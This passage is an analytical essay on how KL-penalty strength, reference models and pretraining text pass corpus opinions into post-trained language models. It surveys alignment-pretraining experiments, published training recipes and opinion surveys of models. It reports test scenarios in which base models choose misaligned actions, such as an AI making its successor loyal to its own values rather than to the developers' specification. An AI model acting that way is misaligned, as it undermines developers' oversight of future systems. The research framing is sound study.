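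π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · π_0(y)^(λ/β) · exp( h(y)/β ).

If the reference model still has the base model's odds on some question, training raises those odds to the power 1 + λ/β, before accounting for the raters' preferences. In the example where the reference model calls eating meat acceptable nine times out of ten, suppose the raters are evenly split. With an unbiased reward model, the odds stay at 9 to 1. With λ and β both at 0.1, the odds become 81 to 1, and the minority view falls from 10 per cent of responses to 1.2 per cent.

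Lowering β makes this worse. At β = 0.05 the exponent is 3, and the odds are 729 to 1 in favor of the majority view. A developer who weakens the penalty because they distrust the corpus would therefore get a model that expresses the corpus's majority view more often on questions that divide the raters evenly.

A clear majority of raters can still overcome both the penalty and the reward model's bias. In this example, h must favour the minority view by (β + λ)·log 9 to bring it to one half. At β = 0.1, that means 61 per cent of raters must prefer it, compared with 55 per cent if the reward model is unbiased. Without the penalty, h must still favour the view by λ·log 9, which requires 55 per cent of raters. A 51 per cent majority would then be enough only if the reward model were unbiased.

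Nobody has measured λ for a real reward model on a question like this. The inherited part of a score may not follow the base model's probabilities so closely. If the developer built the reward model on a different family of base models, the inherited part could cancel some of the reference model's influence. DPO and RLVR avoid this problem because neither uses a separate reward model.

### Adding text about AI to the corpus

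Developers who want a different anchor can change the text that the base model learns from. The reference model in the earlier example calls eating meat wrong 10 per cent of the time. Adding enough text to raise this to 30 per cent would multiply the odds by nearly four. If later training applied the same rewards and reached the KL-regularised optimum, the final odds would also be nearly four times what they would have been without the added text. Real pipelines put SFT between pretraining and this later training, so experiments are needed to measure how much of the change survives.

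Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) ran such an experiment in *Alignment Pretraining*, using models with 6.9 billion parameters. They suspected that a corpus full of stories and warnings about dangerous AI might teach a model to behave dangerously. They pretrained each model on about 550 billion tokens and varied only the text about AI. They left the corpus unchanged for one model, removed most discussion of AI for another, and added synthetic documents, about 1 per cent of the total, for two more. These documents showed AI systems in high-stakes situations, behaving well in one model's corpus and badly in the other's.

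They tested the models on 4,174 scenarios, each with a choice between an aligned and a misaligned action. In one scenario, an AI designing its successor can make the successor loyal either to the developers' specification or to the AI's own values. The base models chose the misaligned action at the following rates.

| Version of the corpus | Scenarios that the added documents covered | Scenarios held back |
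|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| AI discussion removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Random guessing would give 50 per cent, so the ordinary model's 45 per cent may reflect confusion as much as a disposition to misbehave. The fall to 9 per cent is a much clearer effect. It also carried over to scenarios the team had written no documents about, although these scenarios came from the same kind of AI safety literature.

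The documents made up only 1 per cent of the corpus, but they had a large effect because they described exactly the kind of situation that the test posed, and the test told the model that it was an AI. When the team instead added classic novels, such as *Huckleberry Finn*, rewritten to include a kind AI companion, the effect on misaligned choices was much weaker. The successful documents also hardly changed the models' scores for broad personality traits such as openness and agreeableness. Adding documents seems to change how a model behaves in particular contexts, and may not change its general character.

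### How much of the change survives

Tice and colleagues then gave all four models the same further training, with SFT on 2.15 million conversations and DPO on about 270,000 preference pairs. When a system prompt asked for a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, the ordinary model chose the misaligned action 34 per cent of the time, and the model trained on text about well-behaved AI chose it 9 per cent of the time. The gap between them was 25 points, down from 36 before the further training.

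On the log-odds scale, which the closed form uses, the difference between the two models fell from about 2.1 to 1.6, so roughly three quarters of it remained. The comparison is rough because the figures are averages over many scenarios and the prompts changed between the two tests. SFT may have caused the decrease.

A model trained on documents about badly behaved AI throughout pretraining began slightly more misaligned than the ordinary model but ended less misaligned, which no simple account of anchoring predicts. Before post-training, it chose the misaligned action 51 per cent of the time, compared with 45 per cent for the ordinary model. After post-training, in a test without the special system prompt, the rates were 27 and 35 per cent respectively. Tice and colleagues suggest that a model trained on many examples of bad behaviour may represent it more distinctly, making it easier for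 later training to suppress.

The timing of the documents also mattered. When the team added them only during midtraining, roughly the last tenth of base-model training, documents about badly behaved AI raised the base model's rate to 67 per cent. After post-training, the rate was still 45 per cent, 10 points above the ordinary model's. On the log-odds scale, a little under half of the original difference remained.

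Adding documents about well-behaved AI only after midtraining worked almost as well as including them from the beginning. A model that saw 500 million tokens of them at that stage had a rate of 15 per cent after post-training, against 13 per cent for the model that had seen about ten times as many throughout. A developer could therefore move the anchor on an existing base model without repeating pretraining. The team measured a drop of 2 to 4 points in average performance on general benchmarks.

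These results show that a change to the corpus can outlast SFT and DPO, but they don't show that DPO's reference model preserved it, because the team didn't vary β or run DPO without a reference. Their safety examples for post-training mostly concerned misuse, such as requests for dangerous information, so little of that data conflicted with what the documents had taught. They also trained only one model per condition and used no reinforcement learning. Models that had learned from the documents were still vulnerable to emergent misalignment from later training.

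### Dispositions that later training hides

A disposition can also survive without showing up in tests of the finished model. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) pretrained models with 1.7 billion parameters on text altered to discourage harmful behaviour. They rewrote harmful web pages to explain the dangers, turned the worst pages into dialogues in which an assistant refuses a request, and turned those dialogues into articles with a moral lesson. They also marked harmful passages with a special tag so that they could steer the model away from such text when it generated answers.

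Before any fine-tuning, a model with ordinary pretraining completed 44 per cent of harmful requests, and the model with altered pretraining completed 11 per cent. The researchers then gave both models the same instruction tuning, which included examples of refusals. Afterwards, both complied with almost no harmful requests, so a test then would have suggested that the difference in pretraining no longer mattered.

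They next fine-tuned both models on grade-school mathematics problems, with nothing harmful in the data. The ordinary model's compliance with harmful requests rose to 38.8 per cent, close to its level after pretraining, while the other model's rose only to 8.4 per cent. Instruction tuning had evidently hidden the ordinary model's tendency to comply without removing it.

No stage of this post-training used a KL penalty, so a penalty can't have preserved the difference. If a stage with a KL penalty had come straight after the instruction tuning, its reference model would have been one that almost never complied with harmful requests. The penalty would have held the model to that behaviour on the stage's prompts for as long as the stage lasted, but later training that weakened the refusals could still have brought out the older disposition.

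Maini and colleagues also measured how each change to the text affected compliance after the mathematics training. Training only on the safest web pages raised compliance slightly, to 43.8 per cent. Adding the rewritten pages to the corpus lowered it to 33.6 per cent, adding the refusals lowered it to 25.1, and adding the moral lessons lowered it to 20.0. The tags account for most of the remaining fall to about 8 per cent. When the team introduced the tags only during instruction tuning, compliance was about 30 per cent.

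Tice and colleagues found, by contrast, that removing text about AI reduced misaligned choices. The two teams removed different things and tested different behaviour, so the findings don't conflict directly. In both experiments, adding examples of good behaviour worked better than removing examples of bad behaviour. But much of what Maini and colleagues added looks like the demonstrations developers normally save for SFT, so their result may come more from teaching refusals early and repeatedly than from changing the opinions in the corpus.

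Neither experiment included long reinforcement learning, and the evidence on its effects is mixed. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) cites one study in which training on documents about an AI's constitution, the written principles it should follow, improved behaviour in ways that could persist through reinforcement learning. It also cites a study in which the effects of midtraining tended to disappear when the model later learned reasoning, and midtraining brought no clear improvement on more realistic tests.

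The weak or missing KL penalty in much reasoning training might explain why the added documents lose their effect. But such training often includes SFT on long worked solutions, which could overwrite that effect by itself. Researchers could separate these explanations by repeating the same reinforcement learning run at several values of β, starting from a base model trained with the added documents and from one trained without them.

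## Published recipes and opinion surveys of released models

The experiments so far used models built for research. Developers who release models for general use have practical reasons for their choice of reference model and β, and some publish both in their technical reports. The value of β indicates how strongly the KL penalty held the trained model to the reference model.

### Reference models and β in practice

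InstructGPT's penalty was weak by the standard of the earlier calculations, with β set at 0.02. Its reward scores are log-odds, so they convert directly into shares of raters. A view that starts in one in a million responses needs a reward advantage of 0.28 to reach half of responses at the optimum, which it has if 57 per cent of raters prefer it. A view that starts at 10 per cent needs only 51 per cent of raters to prefer it. Ouyang and colleagues chose β by testing different values. Coefficients of 0 and 2 both did poorly, and the best results came at about 0.01 to 0.02.

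The reference model was also closer to the pretraining corpus than readers might expect of an "SFT model". The SFT model trained for sixteen passes over the demonstrations served as a baseline. For reinforcement learning, the team trained a separate SFT model for only two passes, with 10 per cent pretraining data mixed in, and used it as both the starting point and the reference.

*Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) reports a β of 0.01 for Meta's smaller chat models and 0.005 for the larger ones. Meta's team first rescaled the reward scores to a standard spread, so the strength of the penalty depends on how widely the scores varied before the rescaling. These β values are half and a quarter of InstructGPT's, but that doesn't mean the penalties were half and a quarter as strong.

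Better reward models have encouraged developers to loosen the penalty. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) reports a fixed β of 0.05 for most runs and 0.0325 for those with 70-billion-parameter reward models. These larger reward models did better with a weaker penalty, but smaller ones did not. If the reward scores are log-odds of rater preference, lowering β in this way reduces from 67 to 61 per cent the share of raters who must prefer a one-in-a-million view for it to become as likely as the alternative.

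In Tülu 3, an open recipe from the Allen Institute for AI, the reference model is further from the pretraining corpus. Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) trained a Llama base model with SFT, then DPO, then RLVR. In the RLVR stage, they used the DPO model as the reference and tried values of β between 0.01 and 0.1. The KL penalty therefore penalized divergence from a model that had already been through two rounds of training on chosen responses.

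DeepSeek-R1-Zero is the opposite case, because the Chinese company DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning directly to a base model, which served as the first reference. No other well-known recipe ties the penalty so closely to the pretraining aggregate. But *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports a β of only 0.001 and says the reference was replaced with the latest version of the model every 400 steps, or about 26 references over a run of 10,400 steps. The rewards came from checkable tasks such as mathematics and programming. A correct answer on these tasks earns far more than the 0.014 points needed to offset the penalty for a response that the reference model would give one time in a million.

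### The pretraining loss in InstructGPT

Only one term in any of these objectives refers to the corpus itself. During reinforcement learning, Ouyang and colleagues added

γ · E[ log π(x) ],

where x is a piece of text from the pretraining corpus and γ sets the weight. It is the pretraining loss with its sign reversed, so a model loses score if it stops expecting minority views in ordinary documents, even on subjects that raters never saw.

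The team found that a stronger KL penalty was no substitute for the pretraining loss. Even with β at 2, a hundred times the usual setting, the model did not fully recover its performance on public language benchmarks, and its reward fell substantially. One likely reason is that the penalty compares the two models only on customers' prompts, while the pretraining loss covers every kind of text in the corpus.

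There is slight evidence that the corpus's faults also came back. The models trained with PPO were generally more truthful than GPT-3 on TruthfulQA, a test built around popular misconceptions. The exception was the smallest model with the pretraining loss (1.3 billion parameters), which did slightly worse than a GPT-3 model of the same size. Pulling a model towards text that contains misconceptions might well have this effect. But the larger models with the pretraining loss didn't show the same drop, so it could easily be an accident of one run.

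Even this term may not preserve the corpus's opinions in the model's answers. It rewards the model for predicting documents, and a network can distinguish a forum post from a customer's question. The model could keep the pretraining loss low by continuing the forum post with the usual mix of views on meat, and still answer every customer in the way the raters preferred. No user would then see the minority view. How much predicting documents and answering customers influence each other depends on how the network generalises, which the objective doesn't determine.

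Later recipes kept InstructGPT's pretraining term, usually abbreviated "PTX", but computed it on different text. *Safe RLHF* (2023) uses the Alpaca instruction data because the pretraining data was not available, so the loss trains the model towards answers that an older OpenAI model wrote. Teams that start from another company's base model have the same problem, since they seldom have its corpus. *Kimi K2* (2025), from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, computes its PTX loss on hand-selected, high-quality samples. The stated purpose is to stop the model from forgetting valuable data and from overfitting to the reinforcement learning tasks. Like SFT data, these samples reflect the judgement of the people who chose them.

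### Recipes without a fixed reference

In his 2026 lecture, Lambert says the KL penalty is disappearing from recipes for agents, models that carry out long tasks with software tools. His examples are GLM-5, from the Chinese company Zhipu AI; Moonshot's models from Kimi K2 to Kimi K3; and the TMax recipe, whose developers had found that a small penalty lowered reward.

*GLM-5* (2026) confirms his account for reasoning tasks. The team started from GRPO and an existing technique called IcePop, and removed the KL term "to accelerate RL improvement". The paper doesn't compare results with and without the term. The formula still contains a β, set at 2, but it limits the mismatch between two programs that run the same model, one to generate responses and one to train on them, and doesn't involve a reference model. Training ignores any token whose probabilities in the two programs differ by more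 than a factor of two.

*Kimi K2* has no frozen reference model either, but its objective isn't free of anything resembling a KL penalty. Moonshot samples several responses to each prompt from the previous version of the model and minimises the average of

( r(x, y) − r̄(x) − τ·log( π(y|x)/π_old(y|x) ) )²,

where r̄ is the average reward of those responses, π_old is the previous version and τ is a positive constant. The loss on a response is zero when the logarithm of the ratio equals (r − r̄)/τ. If training achieved this for two responses, it would multiply the odds between them by exp(Δ/τ), where Δ is the difference in their rewards. This is the rule for the KL-regularised optimum, with τ in place of β and the previous version in place of the reference.

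So Kimi K2's training resembles resetting the reference model at every iteration. Small gains can therefore add up over many rounds. If the odds between two equally rewarded views changed by accident, nothing in the objective would correct the change, and the next round would start from the changed model.

*Kimi K2.5* (2026) still compares the new version of the model with the previous one, but it penalises the square of their log-ratio on each token. It also ignores tokens whose log-ratio falls outside a set interval, whether the response scored well or badly. The team found this masking essential for stability in long tasks with several steps of tool use. *Kimi K3* (2026) presents a model with 2.8 trillion parameters. According to Lambert's lecture, its recipe has no KL penalty and no reference policy.

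These limits address a different kind of drift, between the model being trained and the version that generated the samples. An agent may take twenty or more turns to finish a task, and the developer may update the model while some attempts are still under way. Those attempts then contain responses from an older version, and training on them can become unstable. Lambert considers this drift a bigger problem in such training than drift from the starting model. *Predictive Divergence Masks for LLM RL* (Zhou, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes masks of this type as the usual way to stabilise updates on samples from an older version.

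Limiting how far a model moves in each update does little to limit how far it moves over a whole run. GLM-5's training stops encouraging a token once its probability has risen 28 per cent above its value before the update. If the probability rose by that much every round, a token could go from one in a million to one half in 54 rounds, and long runs have hundreds or thousands of rounds. On-policy training may still keep the model near its starting point, as in the experiments by Shenfeld and colleagues, but the masks don't ensure this.

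The table sets these choices side by side.

| Model | Reference model | β | Replacement of the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT (2022) | SFT model, trained with some pretraining text | 0.02 | None |
| Llama 2-Chat (2023) | Chat model at the start of PPO | 0.01 or 0.005 | None during PPO |
| Tülu 3 (2024), RLVR stage | DPO model | 0.01 to 0.1 tried | None |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero (2025) | Base model at first | 0.001 | Every 400 steps |
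| Kimi K2 (2025) | No frozen reference | No such term | Compares with the previous version at each iteration |
| GLM-5 (2026), reasoning stage | No frozen reference | No such term | Not applicable |
| Kimi K2.5 (2026) | No frozen reference | No such term | Compares with the previous version at each iteration |

### Where a reference remains

GLM-5's last stage of training complicates the claim that its developers abandoned the penalty. After separate stages for reasoning, agent tasks and general conversation, the team found that later stages could damage skills from earlier ones. They repaired this with on-policy distillation, in which the model generates responses and earlier checkpoints act as teachers. In place of a reward, each token receives

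log( π_teacher / π ),

the logarithm of the teacher's probability over the model's own. Averaged over the model's samples, this is minus the KL divergence from the teacher, with the trained model as the first argument. That is the same quantity as the KL penalty, except that here it is the entire objective and no reward competes with it.

GLM-5's training therefore ends with a strong pull towards the model's own earlier versions. The teachers are the final checkpoints of earlier stages, and the prompts come from the sets those stages used. None of the teachers is the base model, so the pull preserves the corpus's dispositions in whatever form SFT and reinforcement learning had left them. *GLM-5* reports removing the KL term for reasoning, but its description of the general stage, where moral or political questions would be more likely to come up, doesn't mention a penalty.

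Some recent recipes have kept an explicit KL penalty. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) reports that the best strength varies by subject, and that a weak penalty or none can work better in mathematics. *GUI-Libra* (2026) argues for a small penalty when training agents to operate graphical interfaces. Without one, the model's outputs became much less varied, which the paper interprets as premature collapse and overfitting. Scores on recorded tasks also predicted success in live use better when the penalty was applied.

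The reward in *GUI-Libra* is only partly verifiable, because several actions on a screen may be correct but the program rewards only the one in the recorded demonstration. The KL penalty was originally meant for a similar problem, in which an imperfect reward becomes less reliable as the model moves away from familiar behaviour. Judgements about contested opinions are at least as imperfect, so the success of RLVR without a penalty is a poor reason to drop the penalty when training on those judgements.

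Other researchers keep a reference model but update it during training. The "EMA anchor" method in *EMA Policy Gradient*, for example, uses an exponential moving average of the trained model as the reference.

The reference model in *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) is a moving average of the model's earlier versions. Each update gives the newest version a small weight and shrinks the weight of all earlier ones. If the old average keeps 90 per cent of its weight at each update, the starting model contributes only about half a per cent after 50 updates. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey whose later versions cover models from 2025, treats the choice between a fixed and a moving reference as an open question. The choice makes a considerable difference to the model's values, because a penalty based on a moving reference eventually preserves whatever values the model has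 acquired in training, rather than those it started with.

Removing the KL penalty from reinforcement learning also does not change earlier training stages. *Olmo 3* (Team Olmo, 2025) describes the Allen Institute's next major recipe, which has no KL term in its reinforcement learning. But the models go through DPO first, and DPO's loss contains a reference model. A developer can therefore truthfully report a β of zero for reinforcement learning even if an earlier stage anchored the model to its SFT version.

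This may be why Lambert's two accounts seem to disagree. In his lecture, he describes the penalty as disappearing, but in *Regularization*, a chapter of his textbook, he calls it the most popular form of regularisation and says that most RLHF implementations use it as of 2026. The lecture's examples are agents and reasoning models, while the chapter is about training on human preferences. The penalty remains most common in the kind of training most likely to involve values.

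All of these recipes come from developers who publish their methods. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google release long reports on how their newest models behave in tests, but rarely disclose a reference model or a β. InstructGPT's settings are more than four years old, and OpenAI's current models may use very different ones.

### Values that enter through the reward

Even without a reference model, the pretraining corpus can still influence the finished system through the reward. For tasks with no checkable answer, such as creative writing, *Kimi K2* describes a critic that supplies the reward by comparing pairs of responses. The critic is the model itself, after some training on preference data. It uses written rubrics, some of which set out the values Moonshot wants its assistant to have, but it can weigh most of the rubrics against what the paper calls "its internal priors".

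Those priors presumably come partly from pretraining, so Kimi's critic may have inherited the kind of bias that Christian and colleagues measured in reward models, although nobody has published a measurement for this critic. With no KL penalty, even a small but consistent bias on a subject that the rubrics don't cover could come to dominate the model's answers.

*Kimi K2* reduces the risk by continually retraining the critic on tasks with checkable answers. This should improve the critic's judgement of facts and reasoning, but there is less reason to expect it to correct a moral leaning, because no program can check whether insects matter as much as cattle.

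SFT is another stage between the corpus and these models. Moonshot built the demonstrations for Kimi K2.5 from the responses of earlier Kimi models and in-house expert models, with human annotation and several rounds of checking. A disposition that Kimi K2 acquired in post-training can therefore reach Kimi K2.5 through the demonstrations, even if no KL penalty ties Kimi K2.5 to Kimi K2.

### Surveying the models

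Opinion surveys study the result of training by measuring the opinions that released models express. The best-known is *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023), which put 1,498 multiple-choice questions from the Pew Research Center's polls of Americans to nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs. For each question, the study recorded the probabilities that the model gave to the answer letters and compared this distribution with the answers of the US public as a whole and of 60 demographic groups. The measure took account of the order of the options, so "strongly agree" counted as closer to "agree" than to "disagree".

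None of the models' answers matched the public's well. The typical mismatch was about as large as the gap between Democrats and Republicans on climate change. The base models' answers were closest to those of people with lower incomes, moderate politics and Protestant or Catholic beliefs. OpenAI's models trained on human feedback gave answers closer to those of liberal, well-educated and wealthier people.

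Santurkar and colleagues noted that the second group resembles the people who rated InstructGPT's outputs. Ouyang and colleagues had surveyed these contractors. Of the 19 who replied, three quarters were under 35, and almost nine in ten had a university degree. About half described themselves as Southeast Asian and about a third as white. The resemblance is suggestive, but the contractors may rarely have had opinions to reward. They marked whether each output expressed an opinion or a moral judgement, and such outputs were too rare for Ouyang and colleagues to find significant differences between models.

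The newer feedback-trained models also concentrated their answers on one option. For instance, they gave Joe Biden an approval rating above 99 per cent when the public was divided. This looks like the preference collapse that Xiao and colleagues predicted, which can produce a near-unanimous answer even when opinions are nearly even in both the reference model and the raters. Suppose the reference model had favoured approval by 60 to 40. At InstructGPT's β of 0.02, a reward advantage of 0.084 would raise approval to 99 per cent, and a response that 52 per cent of raters prefer has that advantage.

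However, the survey can't show that RLHF with a KL penalty caused these changes. According to OpenAI's model index, text-davinci-003 was the only one of these models trained using PPO with a reward model. Text-davinci-001 and text-davinci-002 had supervised training on responses that people had rated highly. Text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 also descended from a base model trained partly on computer code, different from the one in the survey. Some of the difference between "base" and "feedback-trained" models may therefore come from different corpora.

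### Whether base models can answer a survey

Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) raise a more basic problem in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*. They gave 43 models questions from the US Census Bureau's American Community Survey and found that the order and labels of the options largely determined the answers. Many models preferred whichever option was labeled A. When the researchers shuffled the options to cancel this out, the answers approached an even split, regardless of the model's size or pretraining data.

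A model that spreads its answers evenly across the options will appear to agree with any group whose members are evenly divided. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that this explained much of the apparent resemblance between models and particular groups. The base models' supposed affinity with moderate Americans may therefore be due more to how those people's answers are spread than to the corpus.

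Random answering also makes before-and-after comparisons hard to interpret. Suppose a base model picks a letter at random half the time and supports a policy in 80 per cent of the answers where it engages with the question. On a two-option question, the survey would record 65 per cent support. Post-training that taught the model only to read the question properly would raise the figure to 80, and a researcher would see a 15-point shift in opinion although the underlying disposition hadn't changed.

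In *The Political Preferences of LLMs*, Rozado (2024) gave 11 political orientation tests to 24 conversational models, and most scored left of centre. Five base models scored near the centre on average, but Rozado considers those results inconclusive because the base models often failed to answer the questions coherently. The comparison therefore doesn't prove that post-training creates the political lean.

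Open-ended questions avoid the problem with answer letters. Bhatia and colleagues scored written answers partly for this reason, which makes their finding that SFT shifts stances early harder to dismiss as an artefact of answer format. Their comparison starts to be informative at the SFT model, which can follow instructions. An untuned base model may continue a question with more questions or with a news article that quotes both sides.

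### More recent comparisons

Later studies support the loss of variety reported in 2023 more firmly than the political result. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) compared base and post-trained versions of several models on questions from international surveys, and found that the base versions' answer distributions were usually closer to those of the people surveyed. *Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025) tested a much wider range of tasks with many valid answers, and found across three model families that post-training can make a model worse at reproducing a target distribution.

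An even spread of answers gives a base model an advantage in such tests too. If 60 per cent of the public chooses one of two options, a model that picks at random is off by 10 points, and a model that always picks the majority's answer is off by 40. The random model could score better without having learned anything about public opinion. Results on tasks where random guessing scores badly are more convincing evidence that base models hold information about how people differ, and that post-training makes this information less visible.

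By contrast, Christian and colleagues found that instruction-tuned Llama and Gemma models keep the differences between their base models, which shows that something survives post-training. The two findings can both be true, because post-training might narrow each model's answers without changing which words or views it ranks as most likely. The penalised objective would produce a narrow distribution centred on the base model's most likely answer where raters are indifferent or agree with the reference model.

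To test whether a model has kept the opinions in its pretraining corpus, researchers have to measure the corpus, which they can do only for the few models whose developers release the training data. A survey of people can't substitute for this, because the corpus isn't a sample of people. A base model that fitted its corpus perfectly could give answers far from the US public's, and post-training could bring a model's answers closer to the public's by moving them away from the corpus.

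Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) did so for OLMo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute, in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* They drew large random samples from its training data and automatically labeled the documents by political orientation. Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in both the pretraining and the post-training data, and political material made up a larger share of the pretraining data than of the post-training data. The models' stances on policy issues correlated strongly with the predominant stances in the data.

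This is the closest anyone has come to comparing a released model's opinions with its corpus. The correlation is consistent with the model inheriting its opinions from the corpus, but it can't show which training stage is responsible, because the pretraining and post-training data lean the same way. A model that had lost all its pretraining opinions could have picked up similar ones from the post-training data. Distinguishing these explanations would require a corpus and a post-training set that lean in opposite directions, and researchers would still have to separate the effect of SFT from that of the KL penalty.
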